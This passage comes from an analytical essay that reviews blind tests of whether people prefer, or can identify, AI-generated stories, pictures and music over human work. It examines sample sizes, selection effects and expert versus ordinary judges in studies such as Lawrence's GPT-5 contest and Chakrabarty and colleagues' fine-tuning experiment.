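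Farrell's prompts also helped GPT-4o by asking it to imitate the plot and style of Moravia's story. The imitations may have seemed more typically Italian than the original. Readers who tried to name an author suggested Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino for the AI stories, while Moravia's reminded one reader of an English novelist, evidently Nick Hornby from the description.

### Fantasy novelists against GPT-5

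Mark Lawrence's test used a newer model and better-known human writers than most. In August 2025 he posted eight stories on his blog on the theme of "a demon". GPT-5 wrote four, and the established fantasy novelists Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence himself wrote the others. In one of GPT-5's stories, a demon in a second-hand suit asks the narrator for a coffee and then for a name spoken aloud. In Hobb's, a father tells off his daughter for the mess after a sleepover, which turns out to be something in the basement that the girls have summoned with a Ouija board.

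Lawrence reported in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025) that GPT-5 wrote the highest-rated story and that its four stories had a higher average rating than the human ones. One of the other authors also took the test, got four out of five guesses wrong, and chose two AI stories as the best.

The majority was right about whether a human or AI wrote three of the stories and wrong about three, and the votes on the other two were too close to call. Readers were about as accurate as a coin toss, as Lawrence says, but random guesses would have split the votes about evenly on every story. Instead, a sizeable majority took Lawrence's story for human work, which was correct, and a sizeable majority took Wurts's for AI. As with the poems, readers shared ideas about what AI writing looks like, and those ideas were often wrong.

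The novelists had some disadvantages. They normally write long books, and Lawrence says in *So ... is AI writing any good?* (2025) that they wrote their pieces fairly quickly. He chose very short fiction because he thinks AI is best at it and writes badly at greater lengths. A blogger's response, *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, attributes the result largely to weak human stories.

The same post identifies a problem with the order of the stories. Hobb's story depends on the reader not expecting a demon, but Lawrence showed everyone the stories in the same order, with Hobb's eighth, after seven others about demons. Many readers also gave up before the end. About 3,000 people voted on the authorship of the first story, but only 1,129 rated the last. Lawrence himself says the test was not scientifically rigorous.

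### Tests that human writers won or drew

Appel and colleagues used far more stories than any of these tests. They gave 100 students at a German university 50 minutes to write the most entertaining story they could in at most 400 words. Each student had a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023 they gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, the same 100 tasks without the time limit. They then gave 380 people one story each, chosen at random from the 200, and did not mention AI until the end of the questionnaire.

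| Rating out of 7 | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption in the story | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (such as finding it thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in absorption was statistically significant, and only just. If one person read a random student's story and another read a random ChatGPT story, the student's reader would be more absorbed about 56 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's reader would enjoy the story more about 51 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 45 to 57 per cent. Appel and colleagues' data therefore rule out a large difference in enjoyment in either direction.

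The margins of error are also more or less reliable. The 200 stories had 380 readers, about two each, so the spread in the ratings already includes differences between stories. In *Bot or not*, by contrast, each story had about 280 readers, and the spread in their ratings is very weak evidence of how much other stories would differ.

The students' stories may have been more absorbing than ChatGPT's because they used more personal pronouns. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8 per cent of the students' text but only 0.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT hardly ever told a story in the first person. Stories with more personal pronouns of all kinds were more absorbing, and in the researchers' statistical model, pronoun use accounted for most of the difference between the students and ChatGPT. The researchers did not vary the pronouns experimentally, so stories with more of them may also have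 been better in other ways. If pronouns are the cause, a prompt asking for a first-person narrator might remove much of the students' advantage.

Appel and colleagues also expected responses to the students' stories to vary more than responses to ChatGPT's, because some students write much better than others. Responses to both sets of stories varied about equally. But each story had only two readers, so most of the variation probably comes from differences between readers, and the result is weak evidence that the best student stories were no better than ChatGPT's best.

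Other results with stories are mixed. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. In three experiments in 2024, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu compared human stories from earlier research with ChatGPT versions of them. Readers found the AI version less absorbing in one experiment and about as absorbing in the other two, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News. They were also less likely to argue with the AI version's message in two of the three, which matters if a story is meant to persuade. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) called the AI stories nearly as good as the human ones.

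Chu and Liu suggest in Down To Earth that AI writes fluently and believably but lacks creativity and lived experience. They may be right, but the difference Appel and colleagues found in the use of "I" is a more mundane explanation for the same kind of result, and would be much easier to fix.

Human writers have also won blind tests. Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink had readers compare human poems with poems by GPT-2, a model from 2019, and readers rated the human poems higher whether or not they knew which were which. In Lawrence's first contest, in 2023, four human authors did better overall than GPT-4, although GPT-4 wrote two of the three highest-rated pieces.

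### How few works the results rest on

The main tests differ greatly in how many works they used.

| Test | Model | Human works / AI works | People rating | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | GPT-3.5 | 5 / 5 | 696 | AI, by about 1 point in 7 for quality |
| *Bot or not* | ChatGPT | 3 / 3 | 1,682 | AI, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement |
| Farrell | GPT-4o | 1 / 2 | 18 | AI, by 0.5 to 0.6 points in 10, within chance |
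| Lawrence | GPT-5 | 4 / 4 | 1,129 for the last story | AI, on average and for the top story |
| Appel and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 100 / 100 | 380 | Human for absorption, no clear difference otherwise |

In the four tests where the AI scored higher, it was compared with a total of 13 human works. The New York Times quiz, in which readers slightly preferred Claude Opus 4.5, adds five short human extracts. If the organizers had picked 18 other human pieces, the results might have been quite different.

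The two studies that tested many works give a better idea of how ordinary readers respond to AI writing in general, and both found a small preference for the AI or none. Appel and colleagues found that readers enjoyed GPT-3.5's writing about as much as students' writing. In the prompting test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, ordinary readers slightly preferred the AI's writing for quality and had no preference for style. They clearly preferred the AI only after it was fine-tuned.

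Two of the GPT-3.5 results show how much an AI's performance depends on which human writers it is compared with. Readers rated GPT-3.5's poems well above poems by famous poets, but they enjoyed its stories no more than stories that undergraduates had written in 50 minutes. GPT-3.5 may have been better at poems than at stories, but a more likely reason for the difference is that the students were trying to entertain ordinary readers and most of the poets were not. Beating a canonical author in a blind test may therefore be easier for an AI than beating a competent popular writer.

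The results do not establish a trend, although GPT-3.5 tied with students in 2023 and GPT-5 beat professional novelists in 2025. Lawrence's two contests come closest to measuring one, since both ran on the same blog, and the AI went from behind to ahead. But the authors changed between contests, and each had so few stories that one or two good ones could account for the reversal.

Repeating a test with the same human works and a newer model would be more informative. Appel and colleagues put their 100 story subjects online, so anyone with access to the students' stories could give the same tasks to a current model and recruit a few hundred new readers. Because the human stories would stay the same, any change in the gap between human and AI stories would come from the model or from readers' tastes. Including GPT-3.5's original stories would help to separate these two causes.

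## Do the results for images and music match those for writing?

In blind tests, ordinary people have mostly liked AI pictures and music at least as much as human work, as they have with poems, though the evidence for music is limited. They have been better at spotting AI pictures than AI poems. Image generators such as DALL·E and Midjourney make pictures from written descriptions, while Suno and Udio make songs from them, including the singing.

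### Pictures that viewers liked more

The most careful image study is *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), which paired 50 paintings by famous artists with 50 pictures in similar styles by DALL·E 2, a 2022 model, using prompts such as "Claude Monet style garden painting". In one experiment, 127 people at an Australian university chose the picture they liked more in each pair. Nobody told them that AI was involved, and 50 extra pairs, drawn at random from the same pictures, helped hide the purpose.

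Viewers chose the AI picture more often than chance, with an effect size (d) of 0.48. To calculate d, subtract 50 per cent from the average share of choices that went to AI pictures, then divide by the standard deviation between viewers. If viewers' preferences follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of viewers chose AI pictures more than half the time. A separate group of 137 people, who knew that each pair contained one AI picture, identified it more often than chance, with a smaller d of 0.31.

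The more popular the AI picture in a pair was, the easier it tended to be to identify (r = 0.42). This fits poorly with Read's theory that people in blind tests choose whichever work they take to be human. The people choosing had no reason to think about AI, and they tended to prefer the pictures that others recognized as machine-made.

The selection of pictures favoured the AI in two ways. DALL·E 2 produces several images for each prompt, and van Hees and colleagues picked by hand those that best matched the artist's style, discarding clear failures. They also left out famous human paintings, because viewers would have recognized them. They acknowledge that famous works might have done better even with viewers who had never seen them, since whatever made them famous may also make them appealing. Any blind test of pictures has this problem, because the strongest human works are often the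 easiest to recognize.

Viewers in a slightly earlier study had a stronger preference for AI pictures but could not identify them. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, showed 201 British adults 20 pictures by Midjourney v4 and 20 by people, in five styles ranging from Impressionism to traditional Japanese art. On a scale from 0 to 100, viewers' liking averaged 59.2 for the AI pictures and 47.3 for the human ones. The effect size was 1.48, which would mean that about 93 per cent of viewers gave the AI pictures the higher average. (It is not directly comparable with the 0.48 in the other study, which describes choices between pairs.)

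The same viewers rated how likely each picture was to be AI work, from 0 (most likely human) to 100 (most likely AI). The AI pictures averaged 41.7 and the human ones 43.3, so viewers rated the AI pictures very slightly more likely to be human work. This gap is just significant in a simple test (p = 0.04), but in a model that also allows for differences between pictures, its standard error is about 3 points, twice the size of the gap. The 11.9-point gap in liking is much harder to attribute to chance in which pictures were chosen, because it is nearly four standard errors if pictures vary about as much in appeal as in how human they look.

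A more serious problem is that the human pictures may not have been very good. Grassini and Koivisto reran each prompt until Midjourney produced an acceptable image, but they chose the human pictures from copyright-free works on Google Images without considering aesthetic merit. They acknowledge that the two sets are not a fair comparison. Their result shows that Midjourney v4 could make pictures people like, but it is poor evidence that the model had surpassed good painters.

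### Scott Alexander's fifty pictures

In the largest of the image tests, in autumn 2024, Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and about 11,000 readers guessed which 24 were by people and which 26 were by AI. The median reader got 60 per cent right, he reports in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*.

Alexander was highly selective about both the human and the AI pictures. For the human pictures, he mostly chose prestigious works, including paintings by Gauguin, Basquiat and Miró, along with some digital art. He avoided pop art and pictures with legible text or tangled poses such as wrestling, all of which AI handled badly at the time. For the AI pictures, he invited submissions from people who make AI art, rejected the many with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided DALL·E's recognizable "house style".

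As Alexander says, this makes the test unrepresentative of the images people normally come across. It probably lowered readers' scores, since he had removed the most obvious clues. It also affects what the test can show about quality, because the AI pictures had been picked first by their makers and then by Alexander. And because he left out wrestlers, human artists got no credit for being able to paint two people fighting, which the image generators could not do.

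Readers judged largely by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If the pictures had been an even mix of AI and human work, readers would have called 75 per cent of the nineteenth-century ones human, but only 31 per cent of the digital ones. The only Impressionist picture painted by a person was a Gauguin, and it was also the only one they took for AI work.

Alexander also asked readers for their favourite picture. The top two were by AI, as were six of the top ten, and he concluded that most people slightly preferred AI art. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the full set of responses and found that AI pictures made up 55.6 per cent of 9,152 favourites, less than four percentage points above their 52 per cent share of the pictures.

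Most of that lead comes from a single picture, an AI café scene by a river that 642 people chose. Without it and the people who chose it, AI pictures would have 52.3 per cent of the favourites and make up 51 per cent of the remaining pictures. Favourites are also a limited measure of preference, because they don't measure how people felt about the other 49 pictures. A set with a few very popular pictures and many dull ones could easily get the most favourites.

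The reanalysis also contradicts Alexander's conclusion that even people who loathed AI art preferred it when they did not know which pictures were which. He based this on the group's two most common favourites, which were also AI work. Chen and colleagues found that only 47 per cent of the group's favourites were by AI, less than the AI share of the pictures, so the group as a whole leaned slightly towards human work.

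Readers said their favourite picture was human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other readers said so of the same pictures 54.6 per cent of the time. This fits Read's theory better than the Australian experiment does, perhaps because Alexander's readers had judged who made each picture before they named a favourite. But the data would look much the same if people had liked a picture first and then inferred that a person must have made it.

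### What a small image leaves out

In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz discusses Read's objection that Alexander's test measured reactions to a series of jpegs stripped of all context. For paintings, part of what is missing is physical. Van Hees and colleagues cropped every picture to a square and showed it at 200 by 200 pixels, about the size of a large thumbnail. They note that this may have helped the AI, because paintings, unlike DALL·E 2's pictures, have a physical texture that is lost on a screen.

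Mistakes are also harder to see in small images. An artist friend of Alexander's, who goes by Ilzo, was very good at spotting the AI pictures. She particularly disliked one of a ruined gateway, because its ornaments did not look like anything, even something worn down, and some of its arches trailed off halfway. Viewers could hardly notice such faults in a thumbnail. In Alexander's test, which let viewers look more closely, professional artists scored 66 per cent, and those who also hated AI art scored 68 per cent.

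Viewers can miss differences that matter. Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, points out that experts have mistaken works by Rembrandt's followers for his own. They also accepted Han van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer, though even Sumner, an amateur, now finds them plainly inferior. If people learn to see AI pictures in the same way, a test from 2024 may later seem to show what viewers had not yet learned to notice.

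### Ten seconds of music

The most informative test of which music people prefer is by Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*. They took combinations of three tags, such as a genre, an instrument and a mood, from a large collection of recordings by independent artists, and had 12 AI systems generate music from them. About 2,500 people aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services heard pairs of ten-second clips and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

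Listeners ranked Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio, all in versions from mid-2024, above the human recordings. The paper does not give win rates against the human recordings, but they can be estimated. It gives each AI system a strength, and under the model it uses, the chance that a clip from source A beats one from source B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b−a)),

where a and b are the two strengths. The published table leaves out the strength of the human recordings. Such strengths are usually scaled to add up to zero, however, which would put the human recordings at about 0.50, just below Udio.

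| Source | Strength | Estimated win rate against human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 1.18 | 66% |
| Suno v3 | 0.96 | 61% |
| Udio | 0.58 | 52% |
| Stable Audio 2 | 0.29 | 45% |
| AudioLDM 2 Large | −1.37 | 13% |

So AI music in mid-2024 ranged from clips that won two times out of three to clips that nearly always lost. Udio's lead is too small to mean much, because each pair of sources was compared only 100 times. But the test used 100 different human recordings, far more than any of the writing tests that AI won by a clear margin, except those with fine-tuned models. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) mentions an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which listeners who did not know the source preferred AI music 66.7 per cent of the time.

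Ten seconds is long enough to judge the sound of a recording and perhaps a melody, but too short to tell whether a verse builds towards its chorus or whether the third minute is boring. Grötschla and colleagues cut longer tracks down to the ten seconds with the most energy. This removed whatever structure the human musicians had given their tracks, much as The New York Times quiz did by using extracts from novels. The study also used only instrumental versions of the AI music, because many of the systems could not generate vocals. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists short clips and a bias towards instrumental music as limits of one common set of prompts for evaluating music systems, so these problems are not confined to one study.

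### Can listeners tell that a song is AI work?

In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer announced that 97 per cent of people could not tell AI music from human music. According to Deezer (2025), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries and played each of them two AI tracks and one human track. The blind test measured whether people could tell the tracks apart, not which ones they liked.

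The 97 per cent figure also sounds worse than it is. O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* explains that listeners failed unless they judged all three tracks correctly, so someone who got two right counted as unable to tell the difference. A person tossing a coin for each track would fail 87.5 per cent of the time.

Even so, only 3 per cent identified all three tracks correctly, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. Listeners may have assumed that most music is human. If everyone called each track human 80 per cent of the time, regardless of how it sounded, the share with all three right would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent. The tracks may also have been misleading. The human one came from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and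 AI-generated music* (2025). A recording that old may sound odd to someone listening for signs of AI. A test with only three tracks can't separate these explanations.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a better test, with longer excerpts and AI songs from real users. They collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 and paired them with songs by independent artists from 2019, before Suno existed. The songs lasted between one and a half and four minutes. Each of 308 listeners heard two random pairs and two pairs in which software had rated the songs as very similar.

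When listeners picked one song in a random pair as AI-made, they were right 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66 per cent of the time when the two songs were similar, and 75 per cent when the similar songs had lyrics. Similar songs may be easier to judge because differences of genre and mood don't distract listeners from how each recording sounds. But there were only ten similar pairs, and the effect of similarity is uncertain (p = 0.10) in the researchers' main model, which allows for some pairs being harder than others.

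These percentages exclude the 43 per cent of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they could not tell. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, so listeners who gave these answers had failed to identify it. With these answers included, listeners identified the AI song only 34 per cent of the time.

Singing seems to give AI music away more than anything else. Listeners commented on vocals more than any other topic, describing robotic voices or strange pronunciation, and those who answered correctly relied more on vocals, sound and technical details. James O'Donnell found something similar when he tested colleagues at MIT Technology Review with songs in 12 genres. Their average score was 46 per cent, and they were wrong more often than right in a few genres, especially instrumental ones, according to a passage quoted in Longreads' *ai is coming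 for music too* (2025). By leaving out singing, Grötschla and colleagues may therefore have removed the weakest part of AI music in 2024.

Some "AI songs" have lyrics written by a person. Figueiredo and colleagues included posts that Reddit users had tagged as having human-written lyrics. In such songs the AI produces only the voice and instruments, so a listener who praises the lyrics is praising human work.

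### Do trained musicians hear more?

People who play music seem better at detecting AI songs, though the evidence is mixed. In the study by Figueiredo and colleagues, the odds of answering correctly were about 3.5 times as high for listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those with less than a year's experience, after adjusting for age and other factors. Formal musical education did not help in the same way, but knowing about AI music did, which fits the finding in *Bot or not* that familiarity with AI helped readers more than familiarity with fiction did.

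Two other studies found that trained listeners did little better than guessing. In *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), 20 highly trained musicians heard one sample of Beethoven and one generated by a machine. Nine identified the Beethoven as the human piece, nine chose the machine's piece, and two were unsure. The paper presents this as strong evidence that experts cannot tell the difference, but 18 answers about a single pair are compatible with an accuracy of about 26 to 74 per cent.

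In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) used more pieces, playing 18 melodies to 71 musically trained listeners. A composer wrote some, a small program trained on the composer's songs generated others, and the rest were the program's melodies with the composer's revisions. Listeners attributed 54.7 per cent of the human melodies to the wrong source, whereas guessing among the three possible answers would have been wrong about 67 per cent of the time. They had a slight ability to recognize the human melodies and almost none to recognize the other two kinds.

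These results may differ because the listeners heard different things. Chang and Jing tested composition alone, since their melodies had no singing and no full arrangement. A Suno song includes a composition, a performance and a studio production, and any of them can reveal that AI made it. Years of playing may help people notice an unnatural voice or a badly mixed drum without helping them tell who wrote a tune. Similarly, when listeners prefer a Suno clip to an independent artist's recording, they may be responding to a cleaner sound that the artist could not afford rather than to better composition.

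### How far the three media agree

In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, the 230 people in Porter and Machery's study who rated the poems blind gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems 4.18.

| Medium and test | AI system | Liking | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Porter and Machery | GPT-3.5 | AI higher by 1.1 points in 7 | 46.6% correct |
| Stories, *Bot or not* | ChatGPT | AI higher by 6% for quality | 40% and 52% correct |
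| Pictures, van Hees and colleagues | DALL·E 2 | AI preferred, d = 0.48 | Above chance, d = 0.31 |
| Pictures, Grassini and Koivisto | Midjourney v4 | AI higher by 11.9 points in 100 | No better than chance |
| Pictures, Astral Codex Ten | Various, 2024 | AI 55.6% of favourites, 52% of pictures | 60% correct (median) |
| Music clips, Grötschla and colleagues | Suno v3.5 | AI chosen about 66% of the time | Not tested |
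| Whole songs, Figueiredo and colleagues | Suno, 2023–25 | Not tested | 53% and 66% correct |

In most of these tests, across all three media, ordinary people liked the AI work more on average. But several tests compared it with lesser-known paintings, copyright-free images from a web search, recordings by independent artists, or poems by writers who were not trying to please a mass audience. Other human works would have been harder to beat in a popular vote. Alexander's test is an exception, since most of its human pictures were prestigious works, and the AI's lead there was small. When people wrote to a brief for the test itself, as the German students and the American writing graduates did, ordinary readers preferred prompted AI text by much less or not at all. None of the liking results for pictures and music in the table comes from a test where people made new work to a brief. Illustrators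 and session musicians routinely work this way, so such a test would be easy to arrange. Until one exists, it is unclear whether AI leads in pictures because its pictures are better or because the human pictures chosen for comparison were weaker.

The media differ more in how well people detect AI work. Readers noticed a difference between AI and human poems but drew the wrong conclusion about which was which, while viewers of pictures more often got it right. One reason may be that people have had more practice with AI images. Viewers could look for small errors such as malformed hands, which had no equivalent in the poems. This was the most common strategy in Alexander's test, and it worked slightly better than average even though he had removed the worst examples.

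There is too little evidence to say whether AI is further ahead in one medium than in another. No group of judges in these studies compared AI and human work in writing, images and music, and a choice between two clips cannot be converted into a rating out of seven. The main result on how much people liked the music comes from short instrumental clips, whereas most popular music is whole songs with singing.

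Most of the systems are also old. DALL·E 2 and Midjourney v4 date from 2022, and the Suno and Udio versions in the liking test are from 2024. Newer music systems sound more realistic. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners compared pairs of songs, and recent songs from Udio and a similar system, Riffusion, ranked above human songs for realism, while older Suno and Udio songs ranked below them. On the usual scale for such rankings, a recent Udio song would seem more realistic than an older one about 77 per cent of the time. That suggests AI songs have become harder to detect, but people don't necessarily prefer more realistic songs. Chang and Jing's experiment was published in August 2026, but it is weak evidence about the latest commercial systems because its program learned from only 16 songs.

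## Do expert judges agree with ordinary readers?

Expert judges and ordinary readers disagree sharply about AI writing produced by prompting alone, but much less about writing from a model fine-tuned on an author's books. The best evidence is the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, because both groups judged the same pairs of passages. The experts were the 28 writers who had written the human passages, and all but one had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. The ordinary readers were 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain, recruited online.

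Together the two groups made 10,920 judgements, half about quality and half about style. Experts made only 1,440 of these, three for each question about each pair. The table shows the AI's win rates, with odds ratios in brackets.

| AI text | Quality, experts | Quality, ordinary readers | Style, experts | Style, ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
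| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| All three, prompted | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

Of the three prompted models, GPT-4o did best on quality with ordinary readers but tied for worst with experts.

Fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict far more than the ordinary readers'. GPT-4o's win rate on quality rose by 38 percentage points among experts and by only 8 among ordinary readers, who had liked its prompted writing already. (The comparison is not exact, because the researchers fine-tuned models on only 30 of the 50 authors, all of them living.)

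### How the experts voted

The experts usually agreed on a winner, sometimes the AI and sometimes the human, so the win rate of 58 per cent does not mean that they found most pairs nearly even. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports how often the majority of the three experts favoured each side. Those figures, together with the win rates and kappas, are enough to estimate how the votes on quality were split.

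| Pairs | All three chose human | Two of three chose human | Two of three chose AI | All three chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted (150) | 75 | 49 | 4 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned (90) | 29 | 5 | 17 | 39 |

When the AI passages came from fine-tuned models, the three experts were unanimous on about three-quarters of the pairs. If each had voted independently with a 58 per cent chance of choosing the AI passage, they would have been unanimous on about a quarter. So the experts clearly preferred the AI passage in some pairs and the human passage in others.

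This makes the overall preference for the AI less certain. The published 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's win rate on quality among experts, 52 to 64 per cent, does not account for variation between pairs. Treating each pair as a single observation widens it to about 49 to 67 per cent, and it should be wider still because each AI passage appears in three pairs. The experts may have had no preference on quality. But they clearly no longer favoured the human passages as they had against the prompted models, for which the same calculation gives an AI win rate of 22 to 33 per cent. On style, the experts preferred the fine-tuned AI 74 per cent of the time, a preference too large to be easily explained by the choice of passages.

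The 2026 paper also describes the same experiment, with the same 28 experts, so it does not independently confirm the result. Its headline figures are more extreme because they count the majority verdict on each pair. Most experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of prompted pairs and the AI passage in 62.2 per cent of fine-tuned pairs. The paper's 131 ordinary readers, five to a pair, did not differ significantly from the experts on the fine-tuned pairs. A difference did appear with 516 readers, who chose the fine-tuned AI for quality 70 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for experts. Chance differences between judges would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand tries.

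### Did fine-tuning work by removing clichés?

One of the published examples imitates Tony Tulathimutte, an American writer of caustic fiction about people who spend too much time online. A man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows, expects disaster and gets mild congratulations. In the version by prompted GPT-4o, Kant tries out subject lines as though they were tarot cards, and the following weeks stretch like an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the human version. Two objected to the spaghetti simile and two to the tarot simile.

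Fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote about the same events in a voice much closer to Kant's. In its version, the replies to his email amount to "a turbocharged Like button", and he is a little disappointed that nobody has disowned him. All three experts who compared this with the same human passage chose the AI version. They praised its voice and humour, and one found the human passage distant and expository.

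Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference by removing clichés and other marks of AI prose. Dhillon told UMSI News that these marks include over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and a smoothness that felt unearned. Ordinary readers, Dhillon said, gave more weight to clarity and flow. Results from Pangram, an AI detector, support part of this explanation. The detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI work, but only one of the 30 fine-tuned passages (3 per cent) and none of the human ones.

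So fine-tuning removed whatever Pangram responds to. The researchers measured clichés to try to find out whether the experts had disliked the same thing. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés in every passage, and two of the researchers reviewed the lists separately. A phrase counted only if both agreed it was a cliché. Passages with more clichés tended to get higher Pangram scores (r = 0.60).

But clichés accounted for only 16.4 per cent of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' preferences in the prompted pairs. Three measured features, including clichés, together accounted for only 25.4 per cent. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3 per cent, indistinguishable from zero.

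The link between Pangram's scores and experts' choices also adds little to the finding that experts preferred human writing. Among the prompted pairs, moving from the bottom to the top of Pangram's scale divided the odds of an expert choosing a passage for its quality by about 7.5, and so did replacing a human passage with an AI one. The numbers match because Pangram gave nearly every human passage a score close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI passage a score close to 1, so its score was little more than a label for who wrote the passage. The analysis therefore doesn't show that, among AI passages, experts disliked the ones that sounded most like AI.

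To test this directly, an editor could remove the clichés from GPT-4o's prompted passages, leave everything else alone and give the edited passages to new experts. If the win rate rose from 19 per cent to nearly 58, clichés would explain most of the improvement from fine-tuning. A rise to only 25 per cent would mean that most of the improvement came from something else.

Fine-tuning may also have worked by teaching the model more about each author. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, it used 583 times as much text, on average, as prompting did. One fine-tuned passage, which imitates a story by Junot Díaz, mentions a "fukú", the curse in his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*. The word does not occur in the original passage, but one expert listed it among the phrases that made the AI's version sound like Díaz. A model can learn such words from an author's other books even if it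 still writes clichés.

The amount of text does not seem to matter much, at least beyond a certain point. The authors' collected works ranged from about 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the AI did no better with the longer ones. This counts against Dhillon's suggestion that the model struggled with Tulathimutte's style because he has published few books. Readers chose the AI's version of his style only 18 per cent of the time, by far its worst result. Dhillon's other suggestion, that Tulathimutte's abrupt changes of tone are hard to reproduce without making them bland, seems more likely. Readers still chose the AI's passage for quality 56 per cent of the time, so a model can write something people like even when it fails to sound like the author.

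### Was it a fair contest?

The human passages were trained writers' imitations of each author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the originals out of the contest because judges might have read them before or found them online, so the AI never competed with Marilynne Robinson or Han Kang themselves. Readers preferred the AI's version of Robinson for quality 92 per cent of the time, but they were comparing it with imitations by three young writers. Ordinary readers cast seven-eighths of the votes, as they did for every author.

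Wageman objects that people write worse when imitating. That may well apply here, because several of these writers have won prestigious fellowships or book contracts, presumably for work in their own voices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that the writers may not be very good at mimicry, and that a fee may not bring out their best work. But the writers did get to choose which authors to imitate, and they had as long as they liked.

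Nobody in the contest had to invent a story either. Both sides received an outline of a passage by the original author, which gave them the characters, the events and often the ideas. For example, Tulathimutte invented Kant, his email and the disappointing replies. The contest therefore gave writers and models no credit for being good at thinking up such situations.

The researchers also replaced fine-tuned models' passages that left out part of the outline or copied phrases from the original, and had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies in those models' output. They don't describe any similar editing of the human writers' passages, and the human version of Kant's story still misspells "fantasizing". A few errors probably didn't decide many votes, but the researchers could easily have had both sides proofread.

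Unusually, the experts were judging their peers. None of them judged their own passages, but they had all done the same task, and most had come through similar programmes. They might have favoured the human passages because their fellow students write in ways they have learned to admire. Some might also have recognized a friend's style. But people who have just struggled with an assignment can be hard on other people's attempts at it.

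These biases cannot explain the change after fine-tuning, because the same people judged the same kind of human passage in both conditions. But the biases could still have affected how often the experts preferred the AI in each condition. If the experts were somewhat biased towards their peers, a neutral panel would have preferred the prompted AI a little more than 27 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned AI more than 58 per cent. Editors who had never studied or taught in an American writing programme could have settled this by judging the same 240 pairs.

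The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow claim about experts. In 2024, a model trained on an author's books could write a page in that author's style, from someone else's outline, that experts liked at least about as much as a talented young writer's attempt. The experiment doesn't show how the model would have compared with the young writers' own stories, or with the authors it was imitating.

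### Other panels of experts

Other tests have compared AI with writers working in their own voices. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes two that used expert judges. In one, a 2024 contest called "Pron vs Prompt", the novelist Patricio Pron wrote 60 synopses of imaginary films, each about 600 words long, and GPT-4 wrote 120. Six editors, scholars and writing teachers each rated 120 of the synopses for qualities such as originality and narrative voice, without knowing who had written them. They rated Pron's higher.

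The other test, also from 2024, used 12 stories from The New Yorker. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Three experts, drawn from professors of creative writing, literary agents and trained writers, judged each story on 14 yes-or-no questions about creativity. The human stories passed on far more of these questions than the AI stories did.

Both results agree with what Chakrabarty and colleagues found for prompted models, and the human writers in both were established professionals. Pron's victory is also harder to attribute to the taste of American writing programmes. But a film synopsis is an odd test of a novelist, and one novelist cannot represent novelists in general. The New Yorker stories had been chosen by one of the most selective magazines in the world, while the models wrote each story from a single sentence. Both tests also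 used only models from 2023 or earlier.

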